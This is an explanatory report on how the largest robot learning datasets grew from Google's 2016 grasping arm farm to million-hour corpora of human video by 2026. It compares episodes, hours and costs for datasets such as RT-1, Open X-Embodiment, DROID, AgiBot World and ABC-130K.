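# Growth in the size of the largest robot learning datasets

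## What does a robot learning dataset contain, and how large were they up to 2023?

A robot learning dataset is a collection of recordings of physical tasks, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, that engineers use to train the software controlling a robot. Training produces a policy, a model that turns what the robot senses into its next actions. The largest datasets cover manipulation, which means handling objects with an arm and a gripper or hand. Developers of language models could start with text from the internet, but roboticists had no such stock of data (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*), so people had to make nearly every recording on purpose.

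By 2016 Google had recorded 800,000 attempts by robot arms to pick things up. By 2026 the largest datasets had reached a million hours, but the fastest growth came from recording people wearing cameras or holding instrumented grippers, with no robot involved. Recordings of robots and of people contain different information, so their totals should not be added together. Robot datasets can also be hard to compare with each other, because some teams count attempts, others hours and others images.

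### Inside an episode

The usual unit of a robot learning dataset is the episode, or trajectory, which records one attempt at a task from start to finish. An episode consists of time steps, several per second, and each step pairs what the robot sensed with what it did next. For example, *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy that Google built for a wheeled robot with one arm. Each episode in the policy's training data has a written instruction, such as "place water bottle upright", and a camera image and an action for every time step. The action is eleven numbers. Seven set the arm's movement (three for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper opening), three move the base, and the last switches between moving the arm, moving the base and ending the episode.

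Other datasets store more. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes policies for ABC-130K, a 2026 dataset from two-armed robots, that take in three camera images and 14 joint positions at each step. Some teams add force, touch or sound. Some datasets also label whole episodes. The released RT-1 data has fields for whether the task was feasible and whether the attempt succeeded, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library.

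Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. The training program picks a time step, gives the policy the instruction and the recent images, and compares the predicted action with the one the human operator chose. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to shrink the difference. RT-1 divides the range of each action number into 256 bins, so that predicting an action becomes a choice among bins, and training minimises

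−Σ log π(aₜ | i, x₀, …, xₜ)

over all time steps of all episodes. Here i is the instruction, x₀ to xₜ are the images up to step t, aₜ is the recorded action, and π is the probability that the policy assigns to that action. The sum gets smaller as the policy puts more probability on what the operator did. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. Nothing in the formula measures whether the bottle ended up standing, so the method depends on good examples, and Brohan and colleagues assume that every training episode ended in success.

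Robot learning data comes from four sources. Robot-recorded data contains a physical robot's sensor readings and movements, but each hour of it requires a robot and usually an operator. Wearable-device data records the hand motion of people using handheld grippers or similar devices in a form a robot can copy, but it lacks readings from a robot's joints and motors. Egocentric video shows people at work from a first-person view, sometimes with tracked hand positions, but contains no robot actions. Simulated data, from a physics simulator or a video-generating model, can supply images and actions in any quantity, but it involves no contact with real objects, so a policy trained on it also learns the simulator's errors.

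All the datasets in the history up to 2023 below were recorded on robots. Such data is usually collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot in real time while its sensor readings and movements are recorded. A great advantage of this data is that it matches what the robot's body can do. However, Potter notes that teleoperation is expensive and that working through a machine is clumsy, often without any sense of touch. Potter also understands that only a fraction of what operators record ends up useful for training.

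### Episodes, hours and frames

RT-1's dataset and ABC-130K have similar numbers of episodes, about 130,000 and 134,806 respectively, but ABC-130K's episodes are much longer. They average about 95 seconds and total 3,553 hours.

We can estimate how much shorter the RT-1 episodes are from the part of the data that Google released. The dataset card *fractal20220817 data lerobot* lists 87,212 episodes and 3,786,400 frames, at three frames per second. An average episode therefore has 43 frames and lasts 14.5 seconds, and the release totals about 350 hours. If the unreleased episodes have the same average length, the full 130,000 come to roughly 520 hours, and ABC-130K is nearly seven times as large. The gap is due to the tasks. A typical RT-1 instruction is "pick iced tea can", a single motion, while the operators for ABC-130K folded cardboard boxes and pulled credit cards out of wallets.

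Frame counts are an even worse guide. A frame is one camera image, so the count rises with the frame rate and the number of cameras, neither of which adds new behaviour. Ten seconds of motion give 30 frames from one camera at RT-1's rate of three per second, but 900 from three cameras at thirty per second.

Hours are the closest thing to a common unit for comparing datasets, but teams count them differently. Some report the length of the recordings, and others report robot hours, which may include time between tries. The title of an early grasping paper by Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta gives 50,000 tries and 700 robot hours, or 50 seconds a try. QT-Opt, a Google project from 2018, collected 580,000 tries in about 800 robot hours, or five seconds a try. The two datasets are close in hours but differ more than tenfold in number of tries.

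### Arm farms

The first large collections recorded robots practising by themselves. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 arms at a time for two months and gathered over 800,000 grasp attempts. People later called such setups arm farms. At each time step the robot saved a camera image and the position of its gripper, then moved. At the last step it closed the gripper and checked whether it had picked anything up. Every image from the attempt was then labelled with that result and with the distance and direction the gripper still had to travel. A neural network learned from these examples to estimate how likely a given movement was to end in a successful grasp. No human demonstrated the task, and failed attempts were as useful for training as successful ones.

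*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used seven robot arms to collect 580,000 grasp attempts over four months. It trained a policy with reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves through its own trials by seeking a reward, here 1 for lifting an object and 0 otherwise. At first, a simple scripted routine controlled the arms and succeeded in 15 to 30 percent of attempts. The learned policy took over once its success rate reached 50 percent. Staff swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots alone at night and at weekends. After a final round of 28,000 grasps with the newest policy, the robots picked up new objects in 96 percent of attempts.

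Dasari, Ebert and colleagues (2019) built *RoboNet* for breadth, with about 162,000 trajectories and 15 million frames from seven types of robot at four institutions. They recorded about 104,000 of the trajectories themselves and took the rest from earlier public datasets. The arms had no task to complete and mostly made random movements, drawn from simple hand-written distributions. A model can still learn from such data how a scene changes when an arm moves. Models trained first on RoboNet and then on a few hundred trajectories from an unfamiliar arm did better than models trained only on data from that arm, even when the latter had 4 to 20 times as much of it. But random motion seldom achieves anything a person would want done, which limited what models could learn from more of it.

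### Why demonstrations took over

Grasping from a bin is unusually well suited to unattended practice because the robot can check the result itself and reset the scene by dropping the object back. Few household tasks allow this. For example, a robot moving at random will hardly ever open a jar of pistachios, and if it does, a person has to close the jar before the next attempt.

Researchers knew that demonstrations would avoid this problem, yet for years many regarded behavioural cloning as a weak baseline, because a policy that drifts slightly from the recorded examples enters situations for which it has no example, and its errors compound. *The Three Eras of Robot Learning*, a blog post based mainly on two talks, attributes the change of mind to work on stable hardware, better teleoperation and consistent logging. With cleaner data, imitation performed much better than expected, while reinforcement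 learning on real robots remained unstable and needed many trials. The post is a recollection and doesn't report a controlled comparison, but the datasets support its account.

To collect RT-1's demonstrations, operators holding two virtual-reality remotes stood in sight of the robots and performed 744 different instructions in mock-ups of office kitchens. The trained policy carried out 97 percent of the more than 200 training instructions tested, which made it about as reliable as QT-Opt, but across hundreds of instructions instead of one skill. It also carried out 76 percent of a set of new instructions. Collecting the demonstrations was slow. Thirteen robots needed 17 months, and if the total is 520 hours, each robot averaged about two and a half hours of recorded motion a month. QT-Opt's arms each averaged nearly thirty robot hours a month, with hardly anyone watching.

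Google had not published the RT-1 data by the middle of 2023, and its robot was not on sale. Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) created *BridgeData V2* for other laboratories to use. They recorded 50,365 demonstrations in 24 environments, many of them toy kitchens, using a small arm, the WidowX 250, in a setup costing about $4,000. Operators performed whatever task the scene allowed and rearranged objects and cameras every 50 episodes. Crowdworkers wrote the instructions afterwards. A scripted pick-and-place routine, which often failed but needed no operator, added 9,731 episodes, bringing the total to 60,096.

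Datasets of the same size can differ quite a lot in how useful they are for training. Walke and colleagues trained one policy on about 28,000 episodes covering three skills and another on a nearly equal number covering thirteen. The second policy did significantly better on an unfamiliar pick-and-place task, although the extra skills weren't directly related to picking and placing.

Sources disagree even on the number of episodes in RH20T, a dataset from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Hao-Shu Fang started the project in 2021 and concentrated on tasks with sustained contact, such as cutting vegetables or plugging in a cable. Volunteers steered four types of arm through a device that let them feel the forces at the gripper, and about one recording in eleven was a failure. Fang, Fang and colleagues (2023) report in *RH20T*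 over 110,000 robot sequences, most of them 10 to 100 seconds long, but Walke and colleagues give 13,000 for the same dataset.

The larger figure is 8.5 times the smaller, and each RH20T workstation had nine to twelve cameras. The most likely explanation is that the larger figure includes each camera's video as a separate sequence. The frame count is consistent with this, since 40 million frames over 110,000 sequences, at ten frames per second, is about 36 seconds per sequence. In that case, RH20T contains about 130 hours of robot motion, compared with about 1,100 if all 110,000 sequences were separate performances.

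### Pooling the data of 22 robots

Brohan and colleagues had already tested whether one robot could benefit from another's data. They added 209,000 successful QT-Opt grasps, recorded on a different arm, to RT-1's training set. Success at picking objects from a bin rose from 22 to 39 percent, and performance on the original tasks barely changed. Training on QT-Opt data alone gave a success rate of zero on RT-1's robot.

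*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million episodes between them, and converted the files to one storage format. The collection covers 22 embodiments, meaning the particular bodies that a policy controls, from single arms to four-legged robots. Google DeepMind (2023), which led the effort with academic partners, pooled existing datasets because it judged one this broad too expensive for any single laboratory to collect.

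Joint training also needed a common form for images and actions. The team picked one camera view per dataset, resized the images, and reduced every action to seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. They then scaled each dataset's numbers to a common range. They deliberately left the alignment rough. The numbers may represent a target position for one robot and a speed for another, and the coordinate axes differ too, so the same seven numbers can produce quite different movements. The policy has to infer from the image which robot it is controlling.

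The experiments used data from nine types of arm because the rest arrived later. O'Neill and colleagues trained two policies on the mixture: RT-1-X, which used RT-1's 35-million-parameter network, and RT-2-X, a vision-language model of up to 55 billion parameters already trained on images and text from the web. In 3,600 trials on six robots, the benefit depended on how much data a robot already had. Where a laboratory had only a small dataset, RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method in four of five cases, and its average success rate was 50 percent higher. Where data was plentiful, RT-1-X did worse than the same network trained without the other robots' data, with a success rate of 73 percent against 92 percent on Google's robot. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X reached 91 percent.

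The most striking gain was in skills that appeared in the WidowX arm's data but not in the Google robot's. The large model succeeded at these 27 percent of the time after training on the Google robot's data alone, and 76 percent after training on the pool. Removing the WidowX recordings from the pool lowered the figure to 43 percent, which is good evidence that skills transferred between the robots. Pooling made almost no difference on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds (62 percent without it, 61 with it). The experiments did not test robots absent from the training data.

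Karl Pertsch, one of the organisers, told Davison that the collection's million episodes total about 2,000 hours, so the average episode lasts at most about seven seconds. Most of the skills in the collection are forms of pick-and-place, which takes one short motion, and its sources include QT-Opt, whose grasps last five seconds. A million episodes as long as those in ABC-130K would total about 26,000 hours.

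| Dataset | Year | Robots | Collection time | Episodes | Hours | Who or what moved the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google arm farm | 2016 | 6 to 14 arms | 2 months | 800,000 | – | Robot's own attempts |
| QT-Opt | 2018 | 7 arms | 4 months | 580,000 | 800 | Robot's own attempts |
| RoboNet | 2019 | 7 types | – | 162,000 | – | Mostly random motion |
| RT-1 | 2022 | 13 mobile robots | 17 months | 130,000 | 520 (estimate) | Operators |
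| BridgeData V2 | 2023 | 1 type of arm | – | 60,096 | – | Operators 84%, script 16% |
| RH20T | 2023 | 4 types of arm | From 2021 | 110,000 or 13,000 | 130 (estimate, from the lower count) | Operators |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | 22 types | A few months to pool | Over 1 million | 2,000 | Mixed |

Pertsch also recalled that around 2023 the largest datasets in research use were "on the order of a few tens of hours". That is far too low for Google's own data. RT-1 comes to some 520 hours, 350 of which were released, and QT-Opt had logged 800 robot hours five years earlier. The remark makes more sense for the demonstrations that university laboratories had shared. The original Bridge Dataset had 7,200 episodes and MIME, from 2018, had 8,300; at RT-1's episode length, each would come to around 30 hours. Open X-Embodiment was at least sixty times the size of such collections, and about four times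 the size of what Google had already recorded for RT-1.

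## How much data has been recorded on robots since 2024, and what does an hour cost?

After Open X-Embodiment, the largest new open datasets came from projects that recorded all their own data. By June 2026, the largest of these had about 3,550 hours of demonstrations. Private collections are bigger. One company trained a policy on about 10,000 hours in 2024, and another has 200,000 hours from machines that sort parcels. A usable hour of teleoperated data probably costs several hundred dollars in the United States and between about $110 and $700 in China, though both estimates are based on little evidence.

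### Moving the robots around

The datasets in Open X-Embodiment together covered only about 300 scenes, because most laboratories recorded in a few of their own rooms. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort to record more varied scenes by spreading the work over 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. The project used 18 copies of the same station, a Franka arm on a wheeled desk with three stereo cameras and handheld virtual-reality controllers for steering. In 12 months, 50 people recorded 76,000 successful episodes, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings.

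Operators began each session by wheeling the desk somewhere new, calibrating the cameras and entering every task that the scene allowed. Software then picked a task at random before each episode, so that operators wouldn't favour the easy ones, and sometimes prompted them to change the lighting, nudge the desk or swap objects. They typically recorded up to 100 episodes, about 20 minutes of motion, before moving on. Operators marked roughly 16,000 further episodes as failures. The team released these too but left them out of the total, which therefore covers about 83 percent of the recordings.

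Moving the robots took time, and each one averaged 1.6 hours of successful recording a month, compared with about two and a half for RT-1's robots. But in tests on six tasks, policies trained with DROID did 20 percent better on average than policies that relied on existing large datasets such as Open X-Embodiment, which has nearly six times as many hours.

### Collection centres in China

Chinese companies instead put many robots in one building. AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, opened a collection centre in September 2024. Chen, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, saw a room with a shirt to fold, a kitchen counter and a milk-tea stand, where people repeatedly steered robots through the same motions. In March 2025 the company released AgiBot World, which has over a million trajectories from 100 robots, totalling 2,976.4 hours, according to AgiBot (2025). That is more than eight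 times as many hours as DROID, though the trajectories average only 10.7 seconds.

The newsletter Inside China's Machine collected press accounts of such centres for *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (July 2026). Each robot needs at least one operator, and some tasks need a second person to reset the scene. At a centre in Shandong, 33 collectors work with 31 robots for about 7.5 hours a day. They have a daily quota of recording time, and only takes that meet the standard count towards it. Collectors there repeat one sequence of actions more than a thousand times in a single scenario. Many companies hire collectors through outsourcing firms, and Wang Huijun, the head of Boyue Tech, expects the jobs to move to smaller cities with cheaper land and labour (Yicai Global, *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*).

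The robots record for much less of the day than these shifts suggest. A reporter who visited AgiBot in June 2025 watched one station record about 200 clips a day, or 36 minutes at AgiBot World's average clip length. But an AgiBot executive said the whole centre had recorded just over a million clips in about nine months, which works out at 6.6 minutes per robot per day. According to the newsletter, repairs, rebuilding scenes and missing staff explain the gap. The 6.6-minute average may be too low, because AgiBot had already released a million trajectories by 1 March 2025, six months after the centre opened. If the centre recorded all of them, each robot averaged about ten minutes a day.

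China had more than 70 collection centres in operation by the end of June 2026, with 46 more planned or under construction, according to *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026). The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics runs one with more than 150 robots. Its director, Xia Hualin, told Zhang that it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside partners and that more than 95 percent of its data met the required standard. These are the centre's own figures. Thirty thousand hours is 200 hours for each of 150 robots, which would take 333 working days at the pace of AgiBot's busy station, or over three years at ten minutes every day. The centre may use its robots far more intensively than AgiBot did, or it may count hours differently.

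Some newer collections have less repetition. For AgiBot World 2026, operators worked in shops, homes and other real settings and chose how to do each task as they went. AgiBot plans five releases, and the first, in April 2026, contained "hundreds of hours" (The Robot Report, 2026, *AGIBOT WORLD 2026 dataset is open-source to accelerate embodied AI development*). The dataset keeps episodes in which the operator makes a mistake and recovers. AgiBot says the third release adds the robots' own attempts and recordings of people stepping in to correct them.

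### The largest collections

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, had more data than any of these open projects by October 2024. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports training a policy on about 10,000 hours of the company's own demonstrations, plus open datasets. The company's data covers 68 tasks on seven robot configurations, and 88 percent of its 903 million time steps come from two-armed robots. Those totals imply an average of 25 steps per second, which is plausible for a mix of robots running at up to 50 steps per second. The company does not appear to have published a comparable total for π0's successors.

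ABC-130K, from June 2026, is about a third of that size. Allshire and colleagues wanted complex two-handed tasks on an inexpensive robot, and they note that AgiBot World's robot costs $30,000. They used a separate, private corpus of 7,000 hours for most of their early experiments. The paper lists 134,806 episodes and 3,553 hours for the public dataset, while the dataset card, XDOF's *ABC-130k*, lists 130,703 episodes and 3,590.7 hours. The hours differ by only one percent, but deleting bad episodes can't explain the discrepancy, because the version with fewer episodes is longer.

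In September 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI still described ABC-130K as the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, and no larger one appears to have come out by early December. FineART, which Scale AI and Hugging Face released in October, has 1,718 hours. In November, NVIDIA released a far larger open dataset, but its 100,000 hours are of human motion (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

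ABC-130K's rank is uncertain for two reasons. The first is the Beijing centre's RoboMIND, which has more than 300,000 two-armed trajectories in its December 2025 release. Zhang gives no total in hours, but the trajectories would come to about 900 hours if they were as short as AgiBot World's and about 7,900 if they were as long as ABC-130K's. The second is MT-Opt, an older Google dataset that *FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) lists at 5,556 hours. That figure is probably an estimate from an average length, because it equals 800,000 episodes of exactly 25 seconds. Robots recorded most of MT-Opt while practising 12 tasks, so ABC-130K may still be the largest set of demonstrations.

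The same list gives RH20T 1,111 hours, but Khazatsky and colleagues confirm that its 110,000 sequences count each camera's video separately.

| Dataset or collection | Date | Episodes | Hours | Robot | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | March 2024 | 76,000 | 350 | Franka arm | Yes |
| π0 (company's own data) | October 2024 | – | 10,000 | 7 configurations | No |
| AgiBot World | March 2025 | 1,001,552 | 2,976 | Two-armed, mobile | Yes |
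| Ambi Robotics | November 2025 | – | 200,000 | Parcel sorters | No |
| RoboMIND, December 2025 release | December 2025 | Over 300,000 | – | Two-armed | Yes |
| AgiBot World 2026, first release | April 2026 | – | "Hundreds" | AgiBot G2 | Yes |
| ABC-130K | June 2026 | 134,806 | 3,553 | Two YAM arms | Yes |
| Beijing centre, total delivered | September 2026 | – | Nearly 30,000 | 40 configurations | No |
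| FineART | October 2026 | 40,543 | 1,718 | Two Trossen arms | Yes |

### How fast did the open datasets grow?

Excluding MT-Opt, the largest open total rose from about 2,000 hours in 2023 to about 3,550 in June 2026, an increase of 78 percent, or roughly a quarter each year. But among datasets collected by a single project, the largest grew tenfold in 27 months, from DROID's 350 hours to ABC-130K's 3,553, doubling every eight months.

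The growth rates differ because they are measured from different starting points. Open X-Embodiment combined years of work by 34 laboratories, so a single project had to exceed that total to set a new record. DROID was a single project that prioritized variety over volume, so it is a low starting point. Growth since DROID has been uneven, with AgiBot World 8.5 times as large after one year and ABC-130K only 19 percent larger than AgiBot World 15 months later.

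Comparing one pool of open datasets with another is fairer. Open X-Embodiment, DROID, AgiBot World, ABC-130K, FineART and a 720-hour dataset released with the MolmoAct2 policy total about 11,300 hours, between five and six times the 2023 pool, even without RoboMIND and AgiBot World 2026. The amount of open robot data therefore grew much faster than the record for the largest dataset, but much more slowly than the comparison with DROID suggests.

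### Data from robots at work

Robots that already do paid work can record far more data than robots in collection centres. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines, has collected 200,000 hours of data from sorting 100 million parcels, its chief scientist reports in *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025). The data averages about seven seconds per parcel and is 56 times as long as ABC-130K.

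For most other fleets, the public figures are numbers of robots rather than hours recorded. The research firm Omdia estimates that AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred at most (Fortune, 2026). Neither Figure nor Tesla appears to have disclosed how many hours its robots have recorded. Even a small fleet could produce a lot of data if it had steady work. For example, 100 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would match Ambi's total in one year. Shipments are a poor guide to hours, though, because a shipped robot may spend most of its time switched off or doing something that requires no manipulation.

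Fleet data also tends to cover a narrow range of tasks. Ambi's machines handle parcels of many sizes, shapes and stiffnesses, but they do roughly the same thing with each one. A policy trained on such data could become very reliable at sorting without having any examples of opening a drawer or folding a shirt. DROID has less than a five-hundredth as many hours as Ambi, but the written instructions for its episodes contain 86 different verbs.

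π0's training data had a milder version of this imbalance, because a large part of it was laundry folding. Black and colleagues weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43 in training, where n is its number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data gets about seven times as much weight. This keeps the largest task from crowding out the others, and each extra hour of the same task adds less weight than the one before.

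Getting varied robots to work in the first place is harder. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that there is a "chicken-and-egg problem" because robots must do some useful work before deployment can produce good data, but making them useful probably takes a lot of data. Ambi avoided this by choosing a job that robots could already do well enough to sell. Household robots have no comparable job to start with, so companies still pay people to steer them.

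### What an hour costs

The cost of a usable hour can be worked out from one day at a collection station:

cost per usable hour = (wages + robot + overhead) ÷ (hours recorded × share kept)

For China, *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* uses wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour. For the robot, it uses the average price of Leju's humanoids in 2025, which was 308,100 yuan, or 281 yuan a day over three years. If a robot records 36 usable minutes a day, each usable hour costs 265 to 416 yuan for the operator and 473 for the robot, a total of about 740 to 890 yuan ($110 to $130). At 6.6 minutes a day, the total rises to 3,990 to 4,800 yuan ($590 to $710). At the ten minutes a day that AgiBot's release date implies, it would be about 2,700 to 3,200 yuan. These totals exclude premises, labelling and inspection.

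Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so the newsletter concludes that many centres probably lose money. I̶t̶s̶ ̶c̶a̶s̶e̶

 is weaker for the busiest stations, because it combines AgiBot's output with the price of another company's robot. With the $30,000 robot that Allshire and colleagues mention, at about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the lowest estimate falls to between 580 and 730 yuan, which is within the range that buyers pay.

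American wages are six to nine times higher. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters* puts operator pay at $20 to $35 an hour, and cameras, mounts, furniture and safety equipment at $2,500 to $15,500 per station. The same vendor prices a new Franka arm, the type used for DROID, at $50,000 and spreads the cost over three years (*Why Cost Tracking Matters*). PrismaX, which sells robot data, wrote in 2026 that a complete collection station could soon cost less than $4,000. The table compares the two, assuming an eight-hour shift, AgiBot's 36 minutes of recording a day and DROID's 83 percent share of successful episodes.

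| | Station with a Franka arm | Low-cost station, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and equipment | $52,500 to $65,500 | Under $4,000 |
| Equipment cost per day | $48 to $60 | Under $4 |
| Wages per day | $160 to $280 | $160 to $280 |
| Cost per usable hour | $420 to $690 | $330 to $570 |

Equipment that costs over 90 percent less makes the data only about a fifth cheaper, because most of the money goes on wages. Keeping 95 percent of recordings, as the Beijing centre says it does, would cut the cost by another eighth. Recording for 72 minutes a day instead of 36 would halve the cost. Pay can be higher than the table assumes. In 2024 Tesla offered up to $48 an hour to people collecting data for its Optimus humanoid (Fortune, 2024), and at that wage even the low-cost station would cost about $780 per usable hour. Rent, employment taxes and labelling would add to all these figures, and Robotics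 Center estimates that detailed labelling can cost as much as the operator.

The evidence that the cost is falling is weak. The equipment prices come from vendors, and PrismaX based its $4,000 figure on an arm that it had not tested and that was not yet shipping. The table also assumes the same daily output for both stations, although operators may lose less time to resets when episodes are longer, as in ABC-130K. Measuring a trend would require one producer's wages, robot-days and accepted hours for two different years, and none of these sources includes them.

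## How did datasets reach a million hours without robots?

Companies reached a million hours by recording people instead of robots. Generalist AI, an American robotics start-up, had over half a million hours of data from wearable devices by April 2026, and by November NVIDIA reportedly had a million hours of first-person video with tracked hands. Robots that learn from such recordings still need some robot data for a new task, though perhaps only minutes or hours of it. Simulated practice is even cheaper and has also passed a million hours, but it has helped robots more with walking than with handling objects.

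### Half a million hours from wearable devices

In November 2025 Generalist announced GEN-0, a policy trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. People wearing low-cost devices made the recordings, but Generalist's original description could easily lead a reader to conclude that robots had recorded much of the data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* credited the "real-world manipulation trajectories" to thousands of "data collection devices and robots", and a chart compared the total with the largest robotics datasets. Five months later Generalist announced GEN-1, trained on over 500,000 hours, and wrote that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 had used no robot data.

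The two accounts can both be true if the robots supplied data only for post-training, when a policy learns a particular task on a particular robot. Generalist had over 550 hours of task-specific data for that stage of its GEN-0 experiments. The second account is more explicit, so the 270,000 hours should be counted as wearable-device data.

A growth curve from RT-1 to GEN-0 is therefore misleading. It rises from about 520 hours in December 2022 to 270,000 in November 2025, doubling every four months, but the data source changes from robots to people. A fairer end point is GR00T 2, a policy that NVIDIA announced in November 2026. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that its training data included 23,500 hours of teleoperation. From RT-1 to GR00T 2, teleoperated data grew 45-fold in 47 months, doubling every eight and a half months. Including Ambi's 200,000 hours would make growth in robot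 data look much faster, but those hours come from machines that only sort parcels.

Generalist's own totals don't establish exponential growth either. In November 2025 the company had 270,000 hours and was adding over 10,000 a week. At a constant 10,000 a week, it would have had about 490,000 hours by April, roughly 22 weeks later, which is close to the "over half a million" it reported. An exponential curve through 270,000 and 500,000 implies only about 7,600 new hours a week in November, less than the company was already collecting. Exponential growth starting from 10,000 a week would have brought the total to roughly 600,000 by April. The reported total doesn't rule that out, and Generalist did describe its collection as accelerating, but a steady rate fits the published figures at least as well.

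### How a handheld gripper records actions

A common device for this kind of recording is a pair of robot fingers on a handle, with a trigger that closes them and a wide-angle camera behind them. A person uses it like a pair of tongs. Software works out from the video, often with help from a motion sensor, where the gripper was at each moment, which way it pointed and how far open it was. These measurements give the same seven numbers that Open X-Embodiment uses for an arm.

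A position in somebody's kitchen is useless to a robot bolted to a bench, so the software can express each movement relative to the gripper itself. If the matrix Tₜ describes the gripper's position and orientation at step t, the movement to the next step is

Tₜ⁻¹ Tₜ₊₁

or, in words, something like "forward two centimetres and tilt by five degrees". A robot with the same fingers can carry out that movement wherever it stands, because its controller calculates the joint angles that bring the gripper to the new position. If the robot has the same camera in the same place, its images will also resemble the training images, which show mostly fingers and objects.

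The recording has no joint angles or motor torques because no robot arm was used. The person may have reached around a jar in a way that the robot's elbow can't, or moved faster than its motors allow. Grip force is also missing unless the gripper has force sensors in its fingers, and a two-fingered gripper can't capture everything a person would do with a whole hand. Tracking errors of a few millimetres hardly matter when picking up a towel but can ruin an attempt to plug in a cable.

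But the person can feel the object through the handle. Generalist blames the slow, hesitant motion in teleoperated data on missing force feedback, delays and poor visibility. Its own devices record people working at high speed, which it says helped GEN-1 work faster than earlier policies.

NVIDIA has tested whether handheld data transfers to a robot arm. 易 reports that GR00T 2 learned to assemble a toy truck from handheld-gripper demonstrations alone, and that a YAM arm running the policy succeeded in 60 percent of attempts. The policy had already learned from other robot data in pretraining, so the handheld demonstrations replaced only the robot demonstrations of this task.

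Generalist calls its devices low-cost but gives no price per hour of data. We can estimate it roughly from the American wages used for teleoperation, $20 to $35 an hour, again assuming an eight-hour shift and that 83 percent of recordings are usable. If someone records for only 36 minutes a day, each usable hour costs $320 to $560, slightly less than the $330 to $570 for a low-cost teleoperation station. At four hours a day, the cost falls to $48 to $84. Four hours is an assumption, but it is plausible if people record ordinary work and nobody has to repair a robot or rebuild a scene. Most of the saving comes from recording for more of the day, and very little from not buying a robot. The estimate excludes the cost of the device, labelling and inspection.

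### Video from head-mounted cameras

A head-mounted camera leaves both hands free, so people can film work they would be doing anyway. Computer vision researchers had used such cameras for years to study daily life. Their best-known collection, Ego4D, has 3,670 hours of video from 931 people, according to *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, the start-up Build AI released 10,000 hours of video from factories, then 100,405 hours of manual labour.

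The dataset card for the larger release, Build AI's *Egocentric-100K*, gives a mean of 7.06 hours per worker, which implies about 14,200 workers. Its images are 456 by 256 pixels, about an eighteenth as many pixels per image as in the smaller release, so at the same frame rate it has ten times the hours but fewer pixels in total. It is also plain video, with no record of hand positions.

HubEgo-100K is plain video too, although the motion of the phones people wore was also recorded. Amirian and colleagues had 12,227 people film their own work in trades such as bricklaying, sewing and watch repair. Half of them contributed 21 minutes or less, which keeps any one person's habits from dominating. Two vision-language models checked one frame per second for visible hands, and the team dropped recordings where hands were mostly out of view. Other models flagged children, bystanders' faces and private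 documents for removal. The name refers to a target of 100,000 hours, but the first release has 10,124. Paxton (2026) reports in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* that Lightwheel had released all 100,000 hours of a similarly named collection by September 2026.

NVIDIA's Human-1M includes continuous head and hand tracking. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), on NVIDIA's blog, confirms that the company has openly released 100,000 hours. O'Shei, citing a social media post by NVIDIA, puts the internal corpus at a million hours. That figure is plausible, since GR00T 2 alone trained on about 403,000 hours of human video. Human video made up 92 percent of the policy's pretraining hours, teleoperation 5 percent, and handheld grippers 2 percent.

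*HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) also has a million hours, but its footage is of a different kind. It combines videos from online platforms and search engines with existing datasets and some original recordings. The corpus mixes first-person and third-person views and includes sport and the movements of video game characters. Software cut the videos into clips, removed duplicates and poor footage, and estimated the positions of hands and bodies. A clip counts as "robot-ready" if its motion fits a standard humanoid skeleton with an error below 15 millimetres and more than 60 percent of its frames are valid. An error of that size may be fine for waving an arm but is too large for threading a needle. For training manipulation policies, the number of hours that pass a test like this matters more than the total.

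| Corpus | Date | Hours | People recorded | Hand positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric-10K | 2025 | 10,000 | Factory workers | None |
| Egocentric-100K | 2025 | 100,405 | Manual workers | None |
| EgoScale | February 2026 | 20,854 | Varied | Wrists and fingers |
| HumanNet | 2026 | 1,000,000 | Mostly varied online footage | Estimated by software |
| EgoSuite-Open100K | By September 2026 | 100,000 | Home, building and shop tasks | – |
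| HubEgo-100K, first release | November 2026 | 10,124 | Skilled workers | None |
| Open-HumanWAM-50K | November 2026 | 50,000 | – | Annotated |
| Human-1M, open part | November 2026 | 100,000 | – | Tracked |
| Human-1M, internal | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | – | Tracked |
| Xperience-10M | – | 10,000 | – | Motion capture |

The name *Xperience-10M* can also mislead, because the ten million refers to interactions, which average 3.6 seconds each. However, its 10,000 hours are unusually rich, with six video streams, depth, sound and whole-body motion capture.

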